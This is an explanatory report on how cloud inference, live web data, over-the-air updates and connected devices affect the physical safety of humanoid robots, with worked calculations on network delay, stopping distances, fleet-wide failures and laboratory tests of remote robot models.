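# Safety risks of humanoid robots that depend on cloud computing, live internet data and connected devices

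## What a connected android is and which parts run where

An android, or humanoid robot, is a robot shaped roughly like a human. It has a torso, a head with cameras, two arms and, on most models, two legs. A connected android relies on computers outside its body for some of its perception, planning or knowledge. These computers may be in a distant data centre (the cloud) or nearby, such as a server in the same building (the edge). The robot may also search the web, download software updates and control connected locks and lifts. These connections make the robot more capable, but a network fault, an inaccurate web page or a bad update can cause it to fall or move an arm unsafely. A safety assessment therefore has to cover these outside systems as well as the robot.

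The roboticist James Kuffner coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. Around the same time, the European research project RoboEarth began building a shared online store where one robot could upload a map, an object model or a task recipe for another to download. Robots could usually wait for that kind of help. But some newer designs run the AI model that produces the robot's movements on a remote computer, so a late response interrupts a motion already under way.

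### From "clear the table" to the joint motors

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "clear the table" to an android. A microphone picks up the sentence and software turns it into text. The robot sends the text, with current camera images, to a planning model. In Google's 2026 range, this is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and returns text, and developers reach it through an online interface (Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). If the request depends on something the cameras cannot show, the planner can look it up first. For example, the previous version of Google's planner could use Google Search to find local recycling rules for sorting rubbish (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, 2025). The planner then returns a list of steps for clearing the table: walk to the table, pick up the glass, carry it to the dishwasher.

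A second model, called a vision-language-action model, turns the plan into movement. It takes one step of the plan together with fresh images and computes where the joints should go next. Many humanoids pair a planner with an action model in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The action model usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out while the model computes the next chunk. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran a pair of desktop arms with chunks of 50 movements, of which the arms executed 20 before switching to a newer chunk. When the newer chunk came late, the arms ran out of movements and jerked to a halt.

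Below the action model, a balance controller turns joint positions into motor commands. This work is demanding on an android because lifting a plate shifts the robot's weight and every step changes what its hands can reach. Meanwhile, the planner checks the images to see whether the glass has left the table and issues the next instruction.

In the published demonstration closest to this task, a humanoid from the American company Figure unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without human help (*Introducing Helix 02*). The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. The video is evidence that the layers can work together, but it doesn't show how often they do.

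| Layer | Its part in clearing the table | Typical rate | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and joint control | Keeps the robot upright and drives each motor | Hundreds of cycles a second or more; 1,000 in Helix 02 | Onboard |
| Movement policy (the action model) | Turns "pick up the glass" into joint positions | About 50 to 200 targets a second | Onboard, or split between body and cloud |
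| Task planning | Orders the steps and checks progress | About once a second or slower | Onboard or cloud |
| Knowledge lookup | Finds out which bin takes a milk carton | Seconds, on demand | Usually cloud |

Most layers run where they do because of their rates. The balance controller runs at 1,000 cycles a second and would miss 100 of them during a network round trip of a tenth of a second, so it stays on the robot. Planning can tolerate a delay of a second, so it can run in the cloud. The movement policy is harder to place because it is fast enough for delay to harm it and large enough to benefit from a bigger computer. Google's first Gemini Robotics model, from early 2025, split this layer, running the large part in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. About a quarter of a second passed between camera image and action chunk, but the robot still executed about 50 movements a second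 because each chunk held several.

The designs also differ in what the planner outputs. Google's planner sends the action model sentences, which a human supervisor could read, while Figure's sends strings of numbers that only the next network can interpret.

### Four connections

Four links run through this arrangement, and they fail in different ways.

Cloud inference means that the robot's AI model runs on remote servers, which receive sensor data and return plans or actions. This lets the robot use a larger model than it could run onboard, but it needs a fast, steady network and an available server whenever it moves. The network load is considerable, with three camera streams from the desktop arms taking about 100 megabits a second in the measurements by Pohland and colleagues. Edge servers shorten the path the data travels, though the robot still has to wait for an external computer.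 In a Los Angeles trial described in ETN's *Nokian tekoälyverkko tekee roboteista nopeampia*, they cut the response time of a robot's visual perception from 502 to 276 milliseconds.

A live knowledge source is a web search, database or other online service that the robot consults while it is acting. It supplies facts that training data could not contain, such as the day of this week's bin collection. The robot then also depends on the content itself, because a working connection can still deliver a page that is out of date or written to mislead.

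Data platforms collect telemetry, the data that robots send to a remote server about their state and surroundings. Developers use this data to train the next model, which they install through the network as an over-the-air update. All robots that share an operator, a cloud service or a software version form a fleet, and an update can spread an improvement or a mistake to the whole fleet in one night. A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables many robots, or several safeguards, at the same time. If the fault is in an installed update, disconnecting the robots from the network does not fix it, because a robot that has been offline all day still runs the faulty model from the night before.

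The Internet of Things (IoT) comprises the everyday and industrial devices that exchange data and commands over a network. An android can use it to unlock a door, call a lift or see through a camera in the next room. The planner that Parada describes can call functions that outside developers define, which is enough to connect it to such devices. The android then depends on locks and sensors whose makers may not have designed them for use by robots. A mistaken plan can also affect devices far from the robot, for example by switching on an oven.

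The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 43 degrees of freedom, is a commercial example. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, read its files and watched its network traffic. The system consists of the robot, a phone app and the manufacturer's cloud services. Motion control runs on the robot itself, where the main motion program kept about one and a half processor cores busy, alongside programs that estimate its posture and run its arms. The chat program exchanged data with an outside server, and the programs for status reports and updates held permanent connections to outside servers. So the G1 uses cloud inference for conversation and a data platform for telemetry and updates, and its nearest networked device is the owner's phone. A lost connection should therefore stop the robot from conversing but not from balancing. The permanent connections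 for telemetry and updates matter more because Mayoral-Vilches also found security flaws in the robot.

### Onboard or remote in 2026

Manufacturers differ in how much computing they run on the robot itself, and Figure is at the onboard end of the range. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* describes the first version of the company's model as running entirely on low-power graphics processors in the robot, without needing a cloud connection. Figure's robots are still connected, however. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, which is investor research, notes that Figure updates its deployed robots over the air and uses long-running factory deployments and data from homes to improve its control software.

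Apptronik's Apollo 2, the humanoid on which Google shows its models, uses the online model as its planner. The action model can now steer the whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) shows Apollo walking to a table, picking up a watering can and setting it in a bin on a low shelf, but does not state where the action model runs. Google offers a smaller action model that runs on the robot's own computer. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists robots with many joints among its weaknesses and does not cover the risks of whole-body control, because the evaluations mainly used standing two-armed robots. An android builder who wants Google's whole-body control therefore cannot simply switch to the offline version.

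The G1 falls between the two because its legs are controlled onboard while its conversation runs on a server. For any of these machines, asking which layer stops working when the connection drops is more useful than asking whether the robot runs in the cloud.

### Contact hazards and semantic hazards

A contact hazard is danger from the android's motion, force, weight or fall, such as when it turns away from the table with a stack of plates and its elbow hits a child. A semantic hazard is danger that depends on what objects, people or instructions mean, such as when the android clears a bottle of bleach off the table by handing it to the child. A force sensor can detect the elbow's impact but not the danger in the handover, because the android moves smoothly and at a safe speed.

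Roughly, the fast onboard layers guard against contact hazards, while the slower layers, which more often run remotely, handle semantic hazards. Google DeepMind recommends much the same division, with a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free paths, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

In practice the division is not strict, because a model that developers reach over the internet also provides some protection against contact. Parada reports that the new planner can detect a person who comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* advertises sub-second latency as a requirement for safe operation in the real world, although a second is a long time when the person is one step away. The model card for the same planner prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably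 injure someone. A builder who takes both documents seriously can therefore use the planner's stop as an extra protection, but not as the robot's safety function, the engineering term for a function whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury.

### Why connect a robot at all

The usual argument for running a robot's models in the cloud is that they are too large for its onboard computer. The models that Pohland and colleagues needed for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects took up at least 50 gigabytes of memory together, more than a common 32-gigabyte robot computer holds. They also had the desktop arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and drop it in a box, twenty times on each computer. The arms succeeded in 80% of attempts with a data-centre processor, 30% with the small onboard computer, and 80% with Nvidia's Thor, a newer onboard computer. For this task,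 then, the reasons to use the cloud instead of Thor are price and battery life.

The battery figures don't apply directly to androids, because the team estimated them for the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, whose motors and sensors draw only about 30 watts. Its 216 watt-hour battery lasts about six hours when its computing runs elsewhere. A large onboard computer can cut that to a little over two hours, which implies that the computer draws about 64 watts. A walking android uses much more power to move its legs. If they drew 300 watts (an assumed figure), the same computer would shorten the running time by about a sixth.

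Sharing also saves money, because one data-centre processor could serve four pairs of arms about as quickly as four separate Thors. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, claims better task success and efficiency when the model runs outside the robot. *Offload or Overload* has seven authors, six of them at Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, but it does report how much accuracy offloading loses. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported a higher success rate for the larger of its earlier-generation models, which averaged 0.8 on seven tasks of fine handling, against about 0.68 for the onboard one.

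A second reason to connect androids is shared learning. Parada reports that with Gemini Robotics 1.5, tasks taught only to a pair of ALOHA 2 arms also worked on the Apollo humanoid. The larger promise is a loop in which robots at work supply data that improves every other robot. *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* (Zheng) quotes an executive of a Chinese robot-data company who said in July 2026 that this loop had not yet started. He said that under the new approach, about 80% of training data comes from people who wear recording equipment while they work, and 20% from real robots. For now, androids in service contribute less training data than their sellers suggest.

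The best safety argument for connecting robots is that a maker who discovers a dangerous fault can correct it in every robot within days. Unconnected robots would keep the fault until a technician visited. But a connection doesn't guarantee that the maker will keep the software up to date. Unitree advertises continuous updates for the G1, yet Mayoral-Vilches found the robot running communication software whose support had ended in May 2023.

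In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot from a distance, for example to help an android that gets stuck while holding a glass. Like cloud inference, teleoperation needs a live connection while the robot moves. Learning and repairs need only an occasional connection, so a builder could include both and still disconnect the robot while it works.

### How far the evidence reaches

Tests on androids themselves are scarce. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security based on 100 earlier studies. Most findings come from other machines, and how well they apply to androids depends on which layer of the system they concern.

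Calculations carry over to androids better than other kinds of evidence. The distance a robot covers during a delay follows from its speed and stopping time, whatever its shape, provided that the inputs are right. Laboratory tests can establish that an effect exists, for instance that a late action chunk spoils a grasp, but seldom how often it would happen in a home. We can learn a good deal about an android by testing the same planning model on a fixed arm, but little about falling. An arm bolted to a bench can reach a safe state, a condition in which it endangers nobody after a fault, by stopping, whereas a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step falls.

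Security examinations are the only kind of evidence that often covers humanoids on sale. They prove that a given model and software version had a weakness, but not that anyone has used it to hurt somebody. Field records show actual harm and outages, mostly among vacuum cleaners and driverless cars, but they give a rate only where someone also counted the hours of operation. Studies of supervision measure how quickly people notice trouble and take over. Human attention is much the same whatever the machine, but people have less time to act if the machine can topple. Standards and laws set out what a maker has to demonstrate, but finding out whether a particular android meets them requires testing it.

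## Calculations of what delay, lost connections and shared servers do to safety

A late response from a server is dangerous because the android and the people near it keep moving in the meantime. Calculations based on speeds, braking and failure rates give a rough estimate of the danger. Most of them apply equally to a fixed arm, a wheeled robot and an android, but stopping is different for an android because it also has to keep its balance.

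### The distance a robot has to keep from a person

One common way to protect people near industrial robots is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the gap between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot stops when the gap shrinks to a minimum, the protective separation distance. The formula for it comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 took in part of that specification. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the distance Sp as a sum of six parts:

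Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves before the robot has come to rest.
- Sr is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or another body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
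- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own position.

Call the person's speed vh, the robot's speed vr, the reaction time Tr and the braking time Ts. The person keeps walking until the robot stands still, so Sh = vh × (Tr + Ts). The robot keeps its full speed during the reaction time, so Sr = vr × Tr. If it then brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half of vr, so Ss = vr × Ts / 2. Collecting the terms gives:

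Sp = (vh + vr) × Tr + (vh + vr/2) × Ts + C + Zd + Zr

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, a study of a robot arm, groups the terms the same way. It multiplies the reaction time by the sum of the two speeds because the person and the robot both close the gap until the robot reacts.

Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, the specification's constant for walking, towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time then adds 0.26 m. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same two speeds, with braking at 2 m/s² and a total of 0.33 m for reach and position errors. Those values give the following distances:

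| Reaction time | Required separation | Increase over 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.64 m | |
| 0.35 s | 2.29 m | 0.65 m |
| 2 s | 6.58 m | 4.94 m |

Few kitchens are large enough for the distance in the last row. A slow industrial arm needs far less room. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 m/s, an arm moving at 0.3 m/s and a reaction time of 0.08 s. These figures give a distance of about 0.35 m if the arm slows at a constant rate.

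A humanoid robot can compensate for some delay by moving more slowly. With 2 m of free space and the values from the table, it can move at up to about 1.25 m/s if it reacts in 0.1 s, and 0.82 m/s if it reacts in 0.35 s. Beyond a reaction time of about 1.04 s, no speed is low enough, because the person's movement alone can close the gap before the robot reacts.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* also calculates that weakening the braking from 2 to 1.2 m/s² increases the required distance by 0.70 m, slightly more than an extra quarter-second of delay would add. The formula assumes that the machine's braking is known, which is reasonable for an arm on a bench but less so for a humanoid, whose braking depends on which foot is on the ground.

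Network delay is only part of the reaction time. Suppose a remote model has to notice the person, and the robot sends it 4 queries a second. Someone who steps into view just after the camera takes a picture may not appear in one for up to 0.25 s. If the answer takes another 0.25 s, roughly the figure for Google's first Gemini Robotics model, the reaction time reaches 0.5 s and accounts for 1.3 m of separation.

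In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculated such a time budget for a real humanoid. The Siemens team set up a Unitree G1 in a factory cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. When someone crosses a light curtain, a safety controller outside the robot sends it a stop command by radio. Detection, processing and transmission normally take about 0.07 to 0.12 s, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 s to come to a stable stand. The team put the worst case at about 1.1 s, but this assumes the normal radio delay. With the longest radio silence that the system tolerates, 0.192 s, the total is about 1.27 s, in which a person can walk 2 m. Most of this time is the robot's own stopping movement, so a faster network would help this G1 very little. It would help more if a robot had to wait two seconds for a remote model.

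All these distances rest on the assumptions that the person and the robot approach each other in a straight line, that the robot holds its speed until it brakes, and that nobody runs. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the same assumption about the robot but lets the person accelerate. The formula also has no term for a fall, although an android 1.7 m tall that topples forward can hit someone about 1.7 m away. It suits robots that avoid contact, but an interviewee told Tech Briefs that the main value of a humanoid is that it touches things. For a home android, the distance is only a point of comparison, because ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults from the part of the standard on robot applications.

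### Slow responses and outages

A robot that sends 4 queries a second for 8 hours sends 115,200 queries. If one in 1,000 gets a slow response, the robot gets about 115 slow responses, or one every four minutes. These barely change the average response time, which is 0.102 s if a normal response takes 0.1 s and a slow one takes 2 s. Engineers therefore look at tail latency, the delay of the slowest few responses.

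A slow response is harmless if nobody is near the robot. If a person is within reach for 1% of the working day, and slow responses occur at random, about one a day will happen while someone is within reach, or about 400 a year for a single robot. Whether any of them leads to an injury depends on what the robot does while it waits.

*The Tail at Scale*, an article about Google's web services, explains why slow responses are hard to eliminate. Programs compete for the same processor, maintenance jobs start in the background, queues build up in switches and servers, and chips slow down to avoid overheating. The article also shows that slow responses become more common when one request needs many servers. If each server is slow once in 100 requests and a request has to wait for 100 servers, 63% of requests are slow. An android needs far fewer services, but each one it waits for still adds to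 the chance of a delay. If every movement had to wait for three services, each slow once in 1,000 times, the 115 slow responses would become about 345.

These figures assume that the delay on each query is independent of the others, but slow responses tend to cluster. *LA-IMR* (2025), a study of servers for cloud robotics, reports that conventional scheduling lets the slowest 1% of responses take more than five times the average during bursts of demand. Clustering makes interruptions fewer but longer. If an android waits for each answer before sending the next query, ten slow responses in a row, at 2 s each, would leave it without timely guidance for 20 s.

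A service with 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. That could be a single outage or about 2,600 gaps of one second each, and a robot that has to stop safely at each gap fares much worse with the many short ones. If the robot also needs a network provider and a search service, each with 99.9% availability, and the three never fail at the same moment, the total rises to about 130 minutes. An availability figure may also count a response that arrives after two seconds as a success, although a response that late can be as useless to a moving robot as none at all.

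Operators can shorten the longest delays by sending the same request to two servers and using the first answer. *The Tail at Scale* reports a Google benchmark in which sending a second request after 10 milliseconds cut the time within which 99.9% of operations finished from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds, while increasing the number of requests by 2%. *FogROS2-PLR* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robots, which sent each request over separate networks to separate servers. On a wheeled Stretch 3 robot that followed a person indoors, the average delay fell by 36% and the delay of the slowest 1% of requests fell by 33%.

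Chen and colleagues also give a proof that a single server on ordinary networks cannot guarantee a response time. The proof follows almost directly from their definition of ordinary equipment, which always has some chance of missing the deadline. The conclusion still holds in practice, because a robot can lose between 0.1 and 10 s when it switches from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. Adding servers cannot reduce the chance of a late response to zero, so an android always needs a way to behave safely when no response arrives in time.

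### Why an android cannot simply switch off

For most machines, this safe behaviour is easy to define. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and safety, lists three stop categories from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. A fixed arm with suitable brakes can use category 0 and then remain safe without software or electricity.

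An android would fall quickly after a category 0 stop, even if its body stayed stiff. If it is modelled as a rod that pivots freely at the ankle, with its weight 0.7 m above the ground, a 1 degree lean starting at rest grows to about 3 degrees in half a second and about 21 degrees in one second. A real android without power would probably fall sooner, because its knees would also give way.

An android's safe state is standing still with its motors and balance controller running, but the usual methods for certifying an emergency stop assume that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. They compared the G1 with a Siemens emergency-stop design that cuts power through two monitored switches. The part that cuts power has a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The G1 instead relies on a walking controller whose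 failure rate nobody has established, running on a computer that the manufacturer did not build for safety functions.

Robot dogs are easier to stop safely because they are low and have four legs. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, the emergency button on the company's robot dog makes the joints resist movement, and the dog may then settle to the ground under its own weight. An upright humanoid robot that did the same would come down from a much greater height.

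In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to stop the G1 humanoid without falling. They tested it in 179,650 simulated stops, starting from poses and speeds in recordings of human movement. The robot reached a stable stand in 96.4% of them. The rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit was about 2 to 3 m/s. They then made 150 attempts on a real G1, using five movements of increasing difficulty. The robot failed in 1 to 3 of 30 attempts at each of the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 at the hardest. It failed in about half of the attempts at the fourth, based on the 50% failure rate that the paper compares with simulation, but the paper's list of counts gives 1 in 30. The hardware results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the team had not recorded the robot's pose and inferred the falls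 from the output of the same predictor it was testing.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, reported much less reassuring figures for the same model of robot. Their G1 picked up an object from a conveyor, carried it to another place and put it down. In simulation, the robot could not stop safely at 28 to 30% of the moments sampled. For moments taken from runs of the real robot and replayed in simulation, the share was about 35%.

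The two results differ mainly in what they count as a failure. Long and colleagues counted only falls, while Sun and colleagues also counted collisions. In Sun's study, the fallback controller moved the arms to a set position without accounting for the surroundings, and typically the legs stood still while the upper body hit something. Most of the dangerous moments came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A humanoid robot in a kitchen spends much of its time in these positions, with its arms between shelves or over a table, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to domestic work. That figure would improve if the fallback controller took account of the furniture.

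### Freezing, kneeling or finishing the motion

When the link drops, an android can freeze, kneel or finish what it was doing.

Freezing works best when the robot has both feet on the ground. Ding and colleagues point out that if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to complete the step before it can stand still. They cut the connection to their G1 in four ways, three times each, and it reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging but still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Freezing can also leave a hazard in place, for example when a robot stops with a hot pan over the edge of the stove.

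Kneeling brings the robot's weight closer to the floor, so a later fall does less damage. Once the knees and perhaps the hands carry the load, the robot may be able to switch off its motors, which would make kneeling a category 1 stop. But the robot needs clear floor space and a working balance controller until it is down, and kneeling is unsuitable on stairs or with a child at the robot's feet. Long, Sun and Ding all had the G1 finish its stop standing up, so their success rates do not apply to kneeling.

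Finishing the motion after the connection fails avoids dropped plates and half-placed pans. The robot can continue briefly because it already holds the remaining movements in its action chunk. If 30 movements remain and it carries out 50 a second, it can continue for 0.6 s. In that time a person can walk almost a metre, and the movements are based on images taken before the connection failed. Finishing is therefore reasonable only if a sensor on the robot can still interrupt the motion when someone comes near.

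A sensible design would combine the three. *Physical AI* describes a fallback ladder, a ranked list of responses that do not need the failed component. An android could put down what it holds if its own sensors show a clear path, then stand still, and kneel if the outage continues. The survey adds that the robot needs a safe way to wait whenever the delay exceeds its safety margin. Waiting is better than an emergency stop for the many short delays, because a stop can cause a fall. If each of the 115 slow responses in a working day triggered an emergency stop, and 3.6% of the stops failed as in the simulations by Long and colleagues, the android would fall about four times a day. Household movements are gentler than many of those recordings, so the number might be lower.

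Software can also estimate whether a stop is likely to succeed. Long and colleagues let the robot attempt a stop only if two predictors both indicated that it could remain upright, and otherwise made its joints yield so that it sank to the ground. In a test with 16,161 stops, 797 would have ended in a fall without this check. With the check, the robot attempted only 31 of those 797, but the check also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. As a result, the robot went down 2,288 times instead of 797, and all but 31 of these were deliberate. The check reduces total harm only if a deliberate collapse does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop, and Long and colleagues did not measure the harm of either.

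Sun and colleagues built a similar monitor and argue that it can meet SIL 2, an industrial level of reliability, because it recognised more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. At that setting it also raised false alarms in 38% of safe moments. On five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94% of unsafe moments and raised false alarms in 30% of safe ones. Ding, Cui and Wang worked on both this study and the later Siemens one, which describes the monitor's output as a probability that falls short of a certifiable guarantee. Engineers do not yet have a finished standard for testing such a stop, and ISO lists its document for self-balancing industrial robots as a committee draft.

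### One fault in 10,000 robots

Cloud services and shared software also change how failures are distributed across a fleet. If 10,000 androids are in constant use and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of an independent fault that stops it, about one stops every hour. If a single server with the same failure rate controls the whole fleet, it fails on average once every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and all 10,000 androids stop together.

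An average of one robot stops per hour, whether the faults are independent or come from a shared server. With independent faults, ten or more robots would stop in the same hour about once in a thousand years. With a shared server, the operator has to expect 10,000 robots to stop at once within little more than a year. A small support team could handle one stopped robot an hour, but after a simultaneous failure, 20 remote helpers who needed five minutes per robot would be busy for almost 42 hours. If 3.6% of the stops ended in a fall, about 360 robots would fall at nearly the same time, some of them next to people.

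Real fleets lie between the two cases. Engineers calculating the reliability of duplicated safety equipment often assume that a fixed share of faults affects both copies. Ding and colleagues cite a cautious value of 10% for two channels in one safety system, but whether that value fits a fleet of humanoid robots is unknown. If it did, the 10,000 robots would all stop together about once in 11 years. If all the robots in a fleet depend on the same model, cloud region and login service, the share of faults that affect them all could be much larger.

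Duplicate servers help less than they seem to when their delays have a common cause. Suppose each of two servers responds late to one query in 1,000. If the delays are independent, both are late once in a million queries, or about once in nine working days. If the same proportion, 10%, of delays have a common cause, both are late once in 10,000 queries, or about 12 times a day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to achieve because customers cannot control how an internet provider routes their data. They recommend connecting through different providers, but separate routes do not protect against faulty software. *The Tail at Scale* describes how one unusual request can reach untested code on thousands of servers at once and crash them all.

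High demand on shared servers can also cause a fault that affects many robots at once. Chen and colleagues note that cloud operators often install too little capacity to serve every robot at the same time, because they assume this will not be needed. After an outage it may be, since every robot tries to reconnect and requests a new plan. The calculation with a constant failure rate omits this surge in demand, as well as faults introduced by an update on a particular night.

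### What keeping safety functions onboard solves

Designers can avoid much of this risk by keeping every safety function on the robot and using the cloud only to select its tasks. If an onboard sensor detects a person and an onboard controller stops the arm, a slow server adds nothing to the reaction time in the separation formula. An outage then makes the robot less useful but doesn't make it more likely to hit someone.

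For contact hazards this answer is largely right, though it depends on the whole chain from sensor to motor. In the Siemens cell, the stop command comes from outside the robot by radio. The G1 stops by itself if it receives no radio signal for more than 0.192 s, but at the speeds in the worked example, separation can shrink by up to half a metre in that time. An onboard function can also fail. The G1's computer has no safety rating, and an error in its software would affect every robot with that version, connected or not.

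Protection against semantic hazards is harder to run onboard. To refuse to hand a child bleach, the android needs a model that can interpret labels, objects and ages. If only the remote model is large enough for that, part of the protection is remote, regardless of what the design documents classify as a safety function. Object detection involves a simpler form of this trade-off. According to *LA-IMR*, accurate detectors in the cloud can take several hundred milliseconds when servers are busy, while small local ones answer in under 50 milliseconds but are less accurate, which limits their use in safety-critical tasks. This comparison supports the objection only indirectly, because it covers detecting objects and not judging what they mean. A better onboard computer could also narrow the gap.

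A designer can still limit the damage by requiring the remote model's approval before the android hands anything over. The android then hands over nothing while the connection is down, including during the 43 minutes of monthly outage. The delay does little harm because the android can request approval before it begins to move.

The rule does not cover hazards that arise after approval. For example, a child may run into the kitchen after an android has received permission to carry a pan of hot oil. If the remote planner checks the scene once a second and takes 0.35 s to answer, a person moving at 1.6 m/s can travel 2.2 m before the warning arrives. An onboard sensor could stop the android sooner, but it might not distinguish a pan of hot oil from an empty one, or determine that lifting the pan out of reach is safer than standing still. If the designer had the android treat every object as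 dangerous and stop whenever anyone approached, it could not hand a person a glass of water.

The remote model's errors while it is connected probably add more to the semantic risk than outages do. Suppose that the model overlooks 1 in 100 dangerous handovers, and that the android has no check during the 0.1% of the time when the service is down. The outages then raise the share of dangerous handovers that go ahead from 1% to about 1.1%, so the model's errors cause about ten times as many as the outages do. Connection problems would account for a larger share if the model were more accurate, or if its answers often arrived too late to use.

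## Laboratory tests of robots run by remote models

Delay lengthens a robot's stopping distance. It also makes the robot worse at its task, because the robot acts on images of a scene that has since changed. Laboratory tests measure this drop in performance and compare ways to reduce it.

Slow responses have been a problem for large robot models from the start. Google's RT-2 applied knowledge from the web to robot control in 2023, but its largest versions ran far too slowly for a robot that has to react, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues note in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026). The model that Google split between the cloud and the robot in 2025 was faster. Its cloud part took less than 160 of the roughly 250 milliseconds between camera image and movement, according to the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

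*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest action model in November 2026. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says the model still runs on cloud servers and that this delays its commands, but doesn't say by how much. Apollo 2 humanoids running the model assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe with a 96% success rate. A remote model can therefore do useful work on a humanoid, but the 4% of failures could range from a dropped part to an arm hitting someone.

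### How an action chunk hides the delay

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, worked with a pair of arms that received 50 movements per chunk. Each movement lasted 20 milliseconds, so a chunk covered one second. Suppose the arms execute 25 movements from each chunk and a response takes 0.32 s, about the longest delay in the study. The exchange then goes as follows:

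1. At 0 s, the robot sends its camera images to the server and continues with the old chunk.
2. At 0.32 s, the new chunk arrives. Its first 16 movements were meant for moments that have already passed, so the robot skips them.
3. From 0.32 to 0.82 s, the robot executes the next 25 movements. At 0.5 s it sends new images, so that another chunk arrives just when it needs one.

The arms never pause, and they would run out of movements only if a response took more than half a second. However, the last of the 25 movements starts 0.8 s after the camera took the images it is based on. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.3 m in that time.

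Delay also makes the robot use later movements in each chunk, which are less reliable because they are predicted further ahead. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives the example of a robot that executes eight movements from each 12-movement chunk. With no delay it executes the first eight, but with a delay of four movements it executes the last eight. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulation, using an arm that dropped a package into a basket. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, success fell from 93% to 76% when the arm used only the second half of each chunk, but was 91% when it waited for the response and used the first half. An outdated view can't explain this difference, because the basket hardly moved.

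### Why movements jerk where chunks join

Two chunks can each be sensible and still not fit together. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, the arm has to jump from one path to the other. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives the same explanation for such jumps and counts network time as part of the delay. Averaging the two chunks makes the jump smaller, but the averaged path may lead straight into the obstacle.

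Black and colleagues instead had the model fill in the new chunk to fit the old one, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. Their method keeps unchanged the movements that the robot will execute before the new chunk arrives. It ties the following movements to the old plan less and less closely, and does not constrain the last ones.

The team tested the new method on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and putting dishes in a sink. The model ran on another computer on the local network, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds to a computing time of 76 to 97 milliseconds. The team then deliberately added another 100 or 200 milliseconds. They made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of task, method and delay that the arms could run. Arms that paused for each response slowed in proportion to the added delay, while those using the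 new method performed no worse. With either added delay, arms that averaged their chunks swung back and forth so strongly that their protective stop shut them down.

That shutdown is the study's closest thing to a safety result. With unsuitable software, a delay of a few tenths of a second made the arms move violently as well as work slowly. The protective stop ended the problem on these fixed arms, but a humanoid robot that cut its power in the same situation could fall.

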